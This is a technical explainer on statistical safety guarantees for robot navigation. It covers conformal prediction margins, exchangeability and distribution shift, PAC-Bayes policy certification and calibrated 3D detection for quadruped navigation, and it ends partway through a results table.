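# Uncertainty quantification for robot navigation: guarantees inside and outside the calibrated conditions

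## What a navigation guarantee promises and when it applies

Uncertainty quantification for robot navigation studies how wrong a robot's learned models can be and how to use that knowledge to put an upper limit on how often the robot fails. Mobile robots use neural networks to find obstacles, judge terrain and predict where people will walk, and these networks can fail with little warning. Engineers therefore try to give a statistical guarantee for the whole system, for example that the robot collides in at most 5% of its missions. Any such guarantee depends on conditions. An in-distribution guarantee holds if the missions in deployment come from the same source as the data used to calculate it. An out-of-distribution guarantee still provides some limit when the missions come from a different source, but it is usually weaker or requires the robot to be more cautious.

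### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to cross a room where three people are walking. A perception network turns camera images into positions of people and furniture, and a prediction network estimates where the people will be over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a path that keeps clear of the predicted positions, and a controller steers the robot along it. The planner and controller can be ordinary, well-understood code, but they rely on the output of two learned components. If a predicted position is half a metre off, a path that clears it by 30 centimetres may hit the person.

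*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) gives an early answer for almost exactly this scene, a simulated robot among three pedestrians. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects the mission, including the people, furniture, floor and light. An episode is one complete mission in one environment, here a single crossing. Lindemann's team generated 4,500 synthetic recordings of the pedestrians, trained a predictor on 2,000 of them and kept 500 for testing. The other 2,000 formed the calibration set, held-out examples used only to measure the predictor's errors. For each calibration recording, the team measured the distance between each pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at a given moment and kept the largest of the three distances. That distance is a nonconformity score, a number that measures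 how wrong the model was on one example.

The scores determine a threshold C, which the planner uses as a margin, enlarging every predicted person by C before it looks for a path. If the real person is within C of the predicted position, a path that stays at least C plus half a metre from that position stays at least half a metre from the real person. Coverage is the probability that the real person lies inside the enlarged region. It gives a safety guarantee only if the planner can find a path with that margin at every step, which the proof by Lindemann and colleagues has to assume. In a crowded room, the margins may leave no path.

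### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the threshold so that coverage reaches a chosen level. Suppose the calibration set supplies K scores, and the engineer will accept a failure probability of δ. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next score stays at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. With 99 scores and δ = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-largest error in the calibration set.

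With very little data, k is larger than K, so the list has no kth score. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this by adding one infinite score to the list, which makes the threshold infinite. For δ = 0.05, this happens with fewer than 19 calibration examples. A robot with an infinite margin cannot move, which is the correct output because 18 examples are too few for this rule to give a 95% guarantee with a finite margin.

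The rule works because of how the new score ranks among the K old ones. If the order in which the examples arrived carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 positions in the sorted list of all the scores. It therefore lands among the k lowest with probability k/(K + 1), and rounding k up makes that fraction at least 1 − δ. The engineer compares the new score with the k-th smallest of the K old scores, not of the full list, but Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the two comparisons always give the same answer. They also show that, when no two scores tie, coverage equals k/(K + 1) exactly, so it exceeds the target by at most 1/(K + 1).

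The argument relies on the K + 1 examples being exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though those are not independent. The argument does not depend on the quality of the predictor. A bad predictor produces larger scores, and hence a larger margin, than a good one, but both reach the same coverage. The larger margin makes the robot more conservative, which can cause it to take long detours or stand still.

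Ordinary engineering habits can break exchangeability. If the calibration examples were also used for training, the model will have fitted them too well, and their scores will be smaller than the score of a fresh episode. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake, in which an engineer picks whichever of two predictors has the lower error on the calibration set, then calibrates it on that same set. This favours the predictor that happened to do well on those examples, while the next episode has no influence on the choice, so the guarantee no longer follows. The mistake is easy to make because the calibration set is often the most convenient held-out data.

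### The average over calibration sets and the set in hand

The 95% in the rule is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it averages over both the random selection of calibration examples and what happens in the next mission. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states that the probability is taken over all K + 1 draws together and is not conditional on either the calibration set or the test case. An operator, however, has one calibration set and may run thousands of missions using the threshold computed from it.

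The true coverage of a threshold varies from one calibration set to another. If the examples are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and K + 1 − k. For 99 examples and a 95% target, this is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Under this distribution, about 44% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true coverage is below 95%, and about one in forty gives less than 90%. With 2,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point.

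A calibration-conditional guarantee deals with this by adding a second probability. With high confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold covers at least 95% of future episodes. Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain this guarantee from the same rule by aiming for slightly more than 95% coverage. With 99 examples and 95% confidence, the engineer has to use the second-largest score as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest. That can be a much larger margin if the errors have a long tail, though the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. The guarantee also requires independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability, which does not by itself ensure that the calibration scores settle around their true distribution.

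The calibration-conditional form is arguably the right guarantee for anyone who signs off a fleet of robots, but it still averages over rooms. Suppose four in five episodes take place in quiet rooms, where coverage is 99%, and the fifth in a crowded room, where it is 79%. Overall coverage is 95%, but people in the crowded room face a 21% failure rate. An engineer can fix this for a few known categories by computing a separate threshold for each, provided each has enough calibration data. Doing so for every exact situation is impossible without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if situations vary continuously, a method that reached 95% coverage in each one, whatever the distribution, would have to include any conceivable outcome in its prediction region at least 95% of the time, making the regions useless to a planner.

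### Frames, episodes and environments

The term "example", used loosely so far, could mean a single camera frame, a whole episode or a whole environment. What the guarantee covers depends on which is meant.

A robot that records eight frames a second collects thousands in a few minutes, but frames from one episode resemble each other far more than frames from different episodes do. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle whose perception model was trained on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, while any one trip probably has only one kind. The inputs from that trip are therefore a skewed sample, even if nothing unusual happens.

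Even a valid per-frame guarantee is weak, because it doesn't determine how many episodes contain an error. With 95% coverage per frame and 20 frames per episode, every frame could be wrong in 5% of episodes and none in the rest, or every episode could contain one bad frame. The second pattern is much more dangerous if a single bad frame can make the robot hit someone.

Lindemann and colleagues treat a whole recorded trajectory as the exchangeable unit, so the moments within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way. To cover all 20 time steps of their scene with a total failure probability of 5%, they compute a threshold for each step at a failure probability of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, using one score per calibration trajectory at each step. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the chances for the single steps, so it is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the steps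 are dependent, but it requires more data and makes the predicted regions more conservative. At 0.25%, the threshold is infinite with fewer than 399 trajectories, and with their 2,000 it is the fifth-largest error at each step. In the test, the predicted regions held over the whole horizon in 498 of 500 trajectories, or 99.6%. The guarantee was 95%, so the regions were somewhat larger than necessary.

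The same reasoning applies one level up, to buildings. Suppose a company records 1,000 episodes in ten buildings. If the robot will keep working in those ten buildings, in the same proportions, then the episodes are a reasonable unit and K is 1,000. If it is going to an eleventh building, its next episode is not exchangeable with the first 1,000, because the new building has its own floor plan and habits. The buildings themselves might be exchangeable, provided that someone picked all eleven in the same way. Then K is ten. Ten scores cannot support any failure probability below 1/11, about 9%, however many episodes lie behind each score. A claim of "95% in new buildings" needs at least 19 buildings. When judging a published guarantee, it helps to count the units that match the claim before looking at the size of the dataset.

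### How conditions shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution in deployment and the one that produced the calibration set. After a shift, the new episode is no longer interchangeable with the old ones, so the premise of the rank argument fails. Three kinds of shift have standard names, based on which part of the data changes. Here x is the model's input, such as an image, and y is the correct output, such as the positions of the people in it.

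| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs x, while the relation from x to y stays the same | A vision model that trained on daytime images runs at night |
| Label shift | The frequency of outputs y, while each output still looks the same | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians |
| Concept shift | The process that generates the data, including the relation between x and y | A drone's actuators wear out, and its learned model of its own motion goes wrong |

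The examples come from Sinha and colleagues. The distinction matters because it determines what kind of data can reveal the problem. Under covariate shift, unlabelled images from the new conditions show how the inputs have changed, and an engineer can reweight old examples to estimate the model's error there. Under concept shift, that may not help. If the furniture in a room has moved, people may approach the middle of the room as before and then turn the other way, so the predictor's inputs look normal and only the outcomes reveal the change. Real shifts tend to be mixtures, since a building at night has both different light and different people in it.

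Some shifts, such as nightfall, come from outside the robot, while others result from the robot's own behavior. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that flies slowly and cautiously while it gathers data on how other agents react to it. If it later relies on models built from that data to fly aggressively, those agents react differently and the models become dangerously inaccurate. The guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues excludes this closed-loop shift by assuming that the robot's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. They concede that this assumption can fail when the robot comes too close to someone, which is presumably when the guarantee matters most.

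### Distributions and the competence of a model

There is no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data in robotics. Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that the term tends to run together.

Distribution shift means that deployment data and training data come from different distributions. It describes populations, so it suits claims about averages, such as the failure rate over a year of missions. Functional uncertainty concerns when a particular model can be relied on for a particular input. A model may fail on a rare input, such as a person in a wheelchair, without any distribution shift, because its training data included too few such cases. A shift may also be harmless. If every wall in a building is repainted, the distribution of images changes, but an obstacle detector may work as well as before.

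The second view also depends on what the robot is doing. A drone can fail to detect an unfamiliar bird far away without consequence, but failing to detect a nearby tree may end the flight. So a measure of competence should ideally reflect how errors affect the mission.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, built a navigation system on the competence view. Their robot drives across a simulated lunar landscape and meets astronauts and human-made objects that were absent from its training images. For each image, the system estimates the probability that the perception model classifies it correctly. This score is the model's confidence multiplied by an estimate of how likely the image is to belong to the training distribution, which is based on how well a second network can reconstruct the image. The score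 was below 0.3 for most images with unfamiliar objects and close to 1 for nearly all correctly classified familiar images. Misclassified familiar images scored between 0.3 and 1, so the score is better at detecting unfamiliar objects than at detecting errors on familiar images.

A score like this is useful at the moment of decision because the planner can steer away from the region where the model is weak. It is not a guarantee in the conformal sense, because the probability's accuracy depends on assumptions, including that reconstruction errors follow a bell curve and that the model's confidence is accurate on familiar images. Under the distributional view, the conformal rule gives an exact limit on the failure rate over many episodes but doesn't indicate which episode will fail.

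Large pre-trained models make the distributional view harder to apply. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider robots that take free-form instructions and run on components trained on internet-scale data. Developers can rarely inspect that data, and it is unclear what it would mean for an image to lie outside the distribution of the internet. They argue for more work on conformal prediction and similar methods, which need few assumptions about how the data were generated and can be added to a large model without retraining it.

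A conformal guarantee is defined relative to the calibration set, which the engineer collects and can describe, so "in-distribution" seems to keep a definite meaning even if nobody knows what the model trained on. But if the calibration episodes come from public recordings, the pre-trained model may already have trained on them. Its errors on those episodes would then be smaller than on new data, and no one can check for this without access to the training data. Using new recordings from the robot's own site avoids the problem.

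### Four kinds of promise

When deployment conditions may differ from calibration conditions, an engineer has to decide which part of the original guarantee to keep. One option is to choose in advance how large a shift the guarantee should withstand, and to enlarge the margin to cover the ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within that distance. Lindemann and colleagues mention this as an extension of their method. Another option is to adjust the margin during operation as errors are observed. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this for a robot that plans with incomplete information about its surroundings. A third option is to add a monitor, which raises an alarm when the learned components may be unreliable, and a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping that does not depend on those components.

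| Promise | What holds | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | The next episode fails with probability at most δ | Deployment episodes are exchangeable with the calibration set |
| Bounded shift | The failure probability stays at or below δ for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibrated one | The real shift is no larger than that distance |
| Long-run average | The share of errors over a long period approaches δ, with no limit for any single moment | The robot can observe its errors soon after they occur |
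| Alarm with fallback | The robot switches to a simpler behaviour when the monitor raises an alarm | The monitor rarely misses a dangerous condition, and the fallback is safe in that condition |

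## Certifying a robot for the conditions it was calibrated on

An engineer can certify a navigation system one module at a time or as a whole. In the first approach, conformal prediction bounds the errors of a learned module, such as a pedestrian predictor, and a proof shows what that bound implies for the path a conventional planner produces. In the second, the engineer runs the complete robot in many sample environments, and a theorem bounds how much worse it can perform in new ones. Both guarantees apply only to conditions drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data or sample environments.

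### From a pedestrian predictor to a safe path

Lindemann and colleagues use a model predictive controller (MPC) to plan the robot's path across a room. At every time step, the MPC uses a model of the robot's motion to compute the best sequence of steering and acceleration commands for the next H steps. The robot carries out only the first command, then observes the people around it again and replans.

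The forecasts come from a social LSTM, a recurrent neural network that runs one copy for each pedestrian and links the copies so that each forecast also depends on the pedestrian's neighbours. To predict further ahead, the network takes its own forecasts as inputs in place of observations. At time t it outputs a predicted position Ŷ_τ|t for every later time τ, and the forecasts tend to get worse as τ increases.

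Calibration happens before deployment. For each pair of t and τ, the team ran the predictor on every calibration trajectory up to time t, measured its error at time τ and applied the conformal rule to those errors. This gives a table of thresholds C_τ|t, one for each moment of planning and each moment planned for. During the mission, the MPC accepts only paths that satisfy

c(x_τ, Ŷ_τ|t) ≥ L · C_τ|t for every τ in the next H steps.

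Here x_τ is the robot's planned position and c is a safety function that turns negative when the robot is too close to someone. In the experiments, c is the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus a chosen safety distance. The constant L limits how much c can fall per metre a pedestrian moves. L is 1 for this function, because a pedestrian who moves one metre gets at most one metre closer to the robot. If the pedestrian's real position is within C of the forecast, replacing the forecast with the real position lowers c by at most L · C, so c stays at or above zero.

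The proof for the whole mission uses only the one-step thresholds. The robot executes one command from each plan, so its position at every moment comes from a plan made one step earlier. It is safe if all T one-step forecast errors stay within their thresholds, and calibrating each threshold at a failure probability of δ/T ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ. The thresholds for later steps are meant to keep the robot out of positions with no safe next step. A longer horizon H helps with that, but the margins grow with the horizon and lead to detours.

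Replanning also makes the robot less conservative. An open-loop planner, which computes one path at the start and follows it to the end, has to use the wide margins of forecasts up to 20 steps ahead. Lindemann and colleagues compared both planners on 500 test trajectories, using a penalty for speed and, indirectly, for long paths. The average penalty was 414 for the open-loop planner and 367.1 for the MPC.

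Their second experiment, a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, shows how practice can depart from the proof. The mission lasts 30 seconds with two decisions per second, so T is 60. CARLA produces data only in real time, which left the team with 1,500 calibration trajectories, and they divided δ = 5% by 30 instead of 60. Summing over all 60 steps then gives a limit of 10% for the full mission. They also found that thresholds for forecasts equally far ahead were similar at different times, and used the smallest one throughout. The planner's simple motion model did not match CARLA's car, so they added slack variables, which let the planner violate a margin, with a penalty, when it would otherwise find no plan.

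The car broke the safety constraint in one of 100 test runs, and the one-step forecasts stayed within their thresholds 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%. These results are good evidence that the method works in this scene. But the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the tested controller, because each of the three changes removes something the proof relies on.

### One score for the whole episode

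Splitting δ across steps uses a lot of data, and an engineer can avoid it by changing the score. For each calibration trajectory, take the largest normalised error anywhere in the episode:

S = max over t, τ and j of ‖Y_τ,j − Ŷ_τ|t,j‖ / σ_τ−t,

where t is the time of the forecast, τ the time it refers to, j the pedestrian and σ_τ−t the typical error of a forecast that far ahead. The engineer applies the conformal rule once to these scores, at the full δ, and gets one threshold C. The largest item in a list is at most C exactly when every item is. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every forecast made during the next episode, for every pedestrian and every horizon, lies within C · σ_τ−t of the truth. There is only one event to cover, so nothing has to be added up over steps.

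Lindemann and colleagues take the maximum only over the pedestrians at each time step. Taking it over all the time steps as well would give one score per episode. In their 20-step room, this would replace the fifth-largest error at each step with the hundredth-largest of 2,000 scores, which a few unusual trajectories would affect much less. The minimum amount of data would also fall from 399 trajectories for 20 steps, or 1,199 for 60, to 19 for an episode of any length.

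The split is overly conservative because prediction errors cluster. When a pedestrian turns unexpectedly, the predictor is wrong for several steps in a row. If all 20 steps fail in the same 5% of episodes, their failure probabilities add up to 100%, even though only 5% of episodes contain a failure. The sum equals the share of episodes with a failure only when no two steps ever fail in the same episode. Clustering probably explains much of the excess coverage that Lindemann and colleagues saw in the room.

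Without the division by σ, the forecasts furthest ahead in time would almost always supply the maximum, and the robot would keep the margin of a two-second forecast even around a person whose next position it can predict to within centimetres. A poor choice of σ makes some margins wider than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds as long as the engineer fixes σ using other data before looking at the calibration scores.

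A maximum over one-step forecasts would be enough for the MPC proof alone and would give smaller margins, but covering every horizon makes the whole plan safe, not just its first command. If the planner finds no solution at some moment, the robot can continue with the previous plan for as long as that plan lasts. If every plan extends to the end of the mission, one plan at the start guarantees that the robot always has a safe plan to follow. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) addresses the problem of ensuring that the planner keeps finding solutions.

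### Certifying a whole policy

A limit on prediction error doesn't cover other failures, such as slipping wheels or a blind spot in the depth sensor. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020; first version by Majumdar and Goldstein, 2018) certifies the entire policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. The engineer samples N environments and must be able to run any candidate policy in each one and record a cost between 0 and 1. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 for a clean run, the expected cost is the probability of a collision.

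A policy tuned on 1,000 environments will perform better in them than in new ones. Engineers usually account for this by holding some environments back for testing. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") theory lets them use the same environments for tuning and certifying, but the guarantee weakens as the tuned choice of policy moves further from the one made before seeing the data.

The engineer first chooses a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at any of the environments. With 50 candidates, the prior might give each 2%. After running the candidates, the engineer picks a posterior P, which puts more weight on the policies that did well. The theorem holds for any posterior, even one that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. At the start of each episode, the robot draws a policy from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P ln(P/P₀), measures how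 far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is zero if P equals P₀ and about 3.9 if P puts all its weight on one of 50 candidates that were equally likely under the prior.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the N environments,

true cost ≤ training cost + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

In this formula, δ is the chance of an unlucky sample of environments, and the right-hand side gives the bound on the collision rate. The guarantee is calibration-conditional because it applies to the sample that the engineer actually has. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and KL = 0, the added term is 0.066, so the finite sample adds 6.6 percentage points to the bound even if the data had no influence on the choice of policy. Putting all the weight on one of 50 policies raises the term to 0.080, so selecting from a short list loosens the bound much less than having only 1,000 environments does.

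Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound. Putting more probability on the best policies lowers the training cost but raises the KL term, so the minimum balances the two. For a finite list of policies, this is a convex problem that a computer can solve exactly from a table of costs. For a neural network, Majumdar and colleagues use Gaussian distributions over the weights and adjust them by gradient descent. Because a collision is a yes-or-no event with no gradient, they train on a smooth substitute, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, and calculate the final bound with the real cost.

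### Why the KL-inverse is tighter

The square root is a simplification of a sharper statement. The original theorem limits the quantity

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the training cost and q the true cost, to at most (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/N. It measures how surprising a collision rate of p in the sample would be if the true rate were q. The KL-inverse is the largest q that still satisfies the limit. To get the square-root form, one replaces kl(p‖q) by 2(p − q)², which is never larger, and solves for q.

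The square-root form makes the same allowance for chance at every collision rate, but the number of collisions in a sample varies a lot for a robot that crashes half the time and very little for one that hardly ever crashes. The square-root limit is therefore loosest, compared with the KL-inverse, at collision rates near zero, where navigation engineers want to be. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and KL = 0, both forms give a limit of 56.6% if the training cost is 50%. At a training cost of 8%, the square root gives 14.6% and the KL-inverse 12.1%. With no collisions in training, the square root gives 6.6% and the KL-inverse 0.9%. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the square-root form because it is easier to optimise, then report the KL-inverse for the resulting posterior.

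### What the bound certified

The main test used a simulated ground robot driving at 2.5 metres per second through a walled area of 10 by 10 metres with 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A depth sensor measures distance along 20 rays, and the policy steers away from nearby obstacles using a weighted sum of the inverse distances. Two parameters determine the weights, and trying several values of each gave 50 policies. The team estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

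| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate at most | Estimated true collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

With 1,000 environments, the guaranteed rate of collision-free traversal is 87.9%, with 99% confidence over the sampling of environments. More data brings the guarantee closer to the true rate but barely changes the true rate itself, because steering rules this simple collide in about one environment in twelve. After training on 100 environments, a more flexible family of policies with ten adjustable weights avoided collisions in about 92.5% of new environments, compared with 91.3% for the simple family. However, its guarantee was weaker, at 77.6% compared with 82.2%.

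The team then trained a policy for a 75-gram drone in 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and flew the drone among real cylinders in a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is encouraging but compatible with any true success rate from about 68% to 99%. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to simulated environments. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The flights therefore tested how well the guarantee transfers from simulated to real motion, but did not test real perception.

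An engineer with one policy, fixed in advance, doesn't need PAC-Bayes. If that policy collides in 80 of 1,000 new environments, an ordinary binomial confidence limit puts its true collision rate at no more than about 10%, with 99% confidence, which is lower than the 12.1% above. PAC-Bayes is useful when there are too few environments to divide between training and testing. However, its guarantee applies to a robot that draws its policy at random, and Majumdar and colleagues concede that a deterministic policy may be preferable where safety is critical.

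A better prior tightens the bound, because good policies already have substantial weight before the data come in. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, build a prior from synthetic environments. They generate many small synthetic datasets, train one policy on each and give the policies equal weight in the prior. They then use real environments only to shift weight between these policies. If the generator is unrealistic, the policies will be poor and the bound weak, but the bound will still be valid. For a drone flying through obstacle fields and an arm grasping mugs, their bounds guaranteed success in 80% to 95% of new environments.

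### Margins that depend on the situation

Later researchers have mostly tried to make conformal margins less conservative. A single margin for all situations is too wide in an open hall and may be too narrow at a blind corner. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) train a small network that uses 20 features, including passage width and obstacle density, to propose a margin for each waypoint of a path. They then compute one calibrated offset on held-out data and add it to every proposed margin.

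In simulations with hidden obstacles, drifting localisation and laser sensors that missed glass, the learned margins gave a success rate of 91.5% and made paths 4.5% longer. A single conformal margin gave a success rate of 87.8% and made paths 12.2% longer. The robot with learned margins spent more of its path within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, 2.9% against 1.8%, so the gain seems to come from putting the clearance in the right places. The conformal calibration does not guarantee these measured success rates, because it runs over single waypoints and its coverage does not limit the share of episodes that fail.

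*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) adapts the margin using conformal risk control, which limits the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of a miss. The engineer defines a loss that shrinks as the margin λ grows, then chooses the smallest λ for which the average loss over the calibration examples and one imaginary example with the worst possible loss is at most α. If the examples are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is also at most α. With a loss of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

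Gonzales and colleagues base the loss on a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe. Their h is the squared distance to a person minus the square of a one-metre safety radius. A filter checks each command and changes it as little as possible to keep h from falling fast enough to cross zero. This check depends on a prediction of what the person will do next, so the filter requires the predicted value to clear the limit by λ. The loss is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds λ. Successive moments of one interaction aren't exchangeable, so the method gives more weight to recent ones and adds a term β to the limit to account for the remaining mismatch. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that β is hard to compute in practice.

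In the experiments, a network estimates λ at each step from the current situation.

| Scene and method | Collisions | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Several people, no margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Several people, fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Several people, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| One person head-on, no margin | 16.0% | 100% |
| One person head-on, fixed margin | 0% | 14.0% |
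| One person head-on, adaptive margin | 2.0% | 78.0% |

The adaptive margin is clearly the best compromise, yet it misses the paper's target of 99% safety in both scenes. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to the network. Risk control produces valid margins offline, and the network is then trained to reproduce them by minimising squared error. This trains it to predict an average margin, so some of its estimates are too small, and no later step corrects them. Kumar and colleagues train first and calibrate afterwards, which is safer because the calibration also accounts for the network's errors.

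The details of the theorem suggest further reasons. To turn a limit on the average loss into a failure probability of γ, the proof adds a margin of (α + β)/γ to λ. With α = 0.01, as in the experiments, and a failure probability of 1%, that margin is at least 1, which is large when the safety radius is one metre. The online algorithm listed in the paper uses λ without the margin. The guarantee also applies to a single time step, and 99% per step allows failures in up to 80% of 80-step runs. Finally, the guarantee is that the robot keeps its one-metre distance, and violations of this constraint were far more common than collisions, at a rate of 53.2% with several people.

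The paper lists distribution shift as a separate weakness. The margins, the model of human behaviour and the network that estimates λ all come from offline data, so a change in how people move would undermine all three.

### What the engineer has to assume

Both procedures need data that represent the deployment: pedestrian trajectories for the MPC, and independently drawn environments for PAC-Bayes control, although Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for a limited shift. Such data are hard to collect with robots. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of data collection for robot learning, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, that each motion constrains what a robot observes next, while wear, payloads and terrain change over time, so independent samples are rare unless someone plans the robot's movements to obtain them.

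Both procedures treat a whole trajectory or environment as one example, so correlation within an episode is not a problem. However, cutting one long afternoon in a lobby into 500 episodes does not produce 500 independent draws. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) addresses the dependence on familiar conditions by pairing conformal prediction with a safe fallback controller.

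The MPC proof also assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step, but an engineer can still bound the risk if the planner sometimes fails. The robot can be unsafe only if a forecast error exceeds its margin or the planner fails, so the probability of an unsafe episode is at most δ plus the probability that the planner fails during the episode. If δ is 5% and the planner fails in 10% of episodes, the bound is 15%. Lowering δ may not reduce the bound, because wider margins block more paths and can make the planner fail more often.

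PAC-Bayes control does not need this assumption. If the policy contains a planner that sometimes finds no path, the measured cost includes those failures, provided that it is defined to count them. A cost that counts only collisions would give a perfect score to a robot that never leaves its starting position, so the engineer should also penalize missions that end short of the goal. Because the certificate covers the whole system, the engineer has to run the sample environments again after changing the planner or sensor. A calibrated predictor's thresholds still hold after a change of planner, as long as the new planner does not alter how people move around the robot.

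## Handling shifts that the robot itself causes

Calibrated thresholds carry over to a new planner only if the planner doesn't change the data the robot collects, and often it does. Suppose an engineer drives a robot through 400 rooms, measures its obstacle detector's errors along the way and computes a margin of 20 centimetres. With that margin, the planner rejects some of the gaps it used before and takes the robot round the other side of a table. From there the camera sees the chairs from behind, partly hidden, and the calibration set has few such views. The detector may be much worse on them, so the margin may be too small even though the rooms and chairs haven't changed.

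Recalibrating on the new route doesn't solve the problem, because the new errors change the margin, which changes the route again. The same loop occurs when pedestrians step aside for the robot, since a wider margin changes the robot's path, which changes where they step. Lindemann and colleagues assume that this closed-loop shift doesn't occur. PAC-Bayes control avoids it by evaluating each candidate policy on the views that policy produces in the sample environments.

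Shifts that the robot causes are easier to handle when the obstacles are furniture than when they are pedestrians. A chair stays where it is whatever the robot does, so engineers can put a simulated camera anywhere in a stored model of a room and measure the detector's error from there. They have no such test for how a pedestrian would have reacted to a path the robot never took.

### Calibrating over every viewpoint

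*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a pre-trained detector for rooms with static obstacles. The detector, 3DETR, turns the point cloud from a depth camera into three-dimensional boxes around objects. The calibration set is 400 simulated rooms, each 8 by 8 metres, with one to five chairs from a library of furniture models. The team ran the detector from the same 2,000 sampled robot states in every room and compared the predicted boxes with the true ones.

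Each room gets a single nonconformity score,

U = the smallest q such that A ⊆ B_s + Δ_q for every sampled state s,

where A is the space the true obstacles occupy, B_s is the union of the boxes predicted from state s, and adding Δ_q moves every face of every box outward by q. So one bad view determines the score of the whole room. If the detector misses a chair completely from one spot, the boxes around the other chairs have to grow until they contain it too. If it outputs no boxes there at all, no inflation is enough and the score is infinite. Obstacles that are hidden or outside the camera's field of view don't count for that viewpoint, because the planner deals with unseen space separately.

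The conformal rule then turns the 400 scores into one threshold. Dixit and colleagues want a calibration-conditional guarantee, meaning 99% confidence that at least 85% of new rooms stay within the threshold. With 400 rooms, this requires setting the threshold at the 44th-largest score instead of the 60th-largest, which the basic rule would use.

The same method works for other perception models if a single number controls the size of the predicted occupied space. For a network that predicts the probability that each point is occupied, that number is the probability above which the robot treats a point as an obstacle.

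### From inflated boxes to a path

A robot that adds the threshold to every box will at first find very little free space. Dixit and colleagues reduce this conservativeness with a filter that combines successive views. Each time new boxes arrive, the robot inflates them and keeps a point marked as occupied only if it has been inside an inflated box in every view so far. Visible space outside the occupied region becomes free, and the free region can only grow. In the simulations, a few updates were enough to open a route.

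Intersecting views like this would be risky with an ordinary per-view guarantee, because each new view could delete a real obstacle. Here, the guarantee covers all viewpoints in a room jointly. If the inflated boxes contain the obstacles from every viewpoint, their intersection does too. In rooms where this condition fails, a single bad view can mark part of a chair as free space, and later views cannot correct the error.

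The planner may use only known free space. It rejects any state from which a collision is unavoidable, such as moving towards an unexplored corner too fast to stop. When the robot can't see a free route to the goal, it heads for an intermediate point on the edge of the known free space and looks again from there.

The guarantee does not depend on the choice of planner, because the calibration scores come from the detector and a fixed set of viewpoints, not from the robot's route. With probability at least 85%, the inflated boxes in a new room are correct from all of these viewpoints. The planner only selects among them, so the boxes are then correct from every viewpoint it selects. The selection may depend on the margin, on earlier detections or on a cost function that someone changes after calibration. As long as the planner keeps to the free space, the collision rate stays at or below 15%.

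### Results with a quadruped and in simulation

The team tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in 30 physical layouts of chairs that were not in the calibration set. They mainly compared it with a second conformal threshold that limits the error rate averaged over rooms and viewpoints. Both thresholds came from simulation, and the team ran each method once in every layout.

| At a promised safety of 85% | Worst case over viewpoints | Average over viewpoints |
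|---|---|---|
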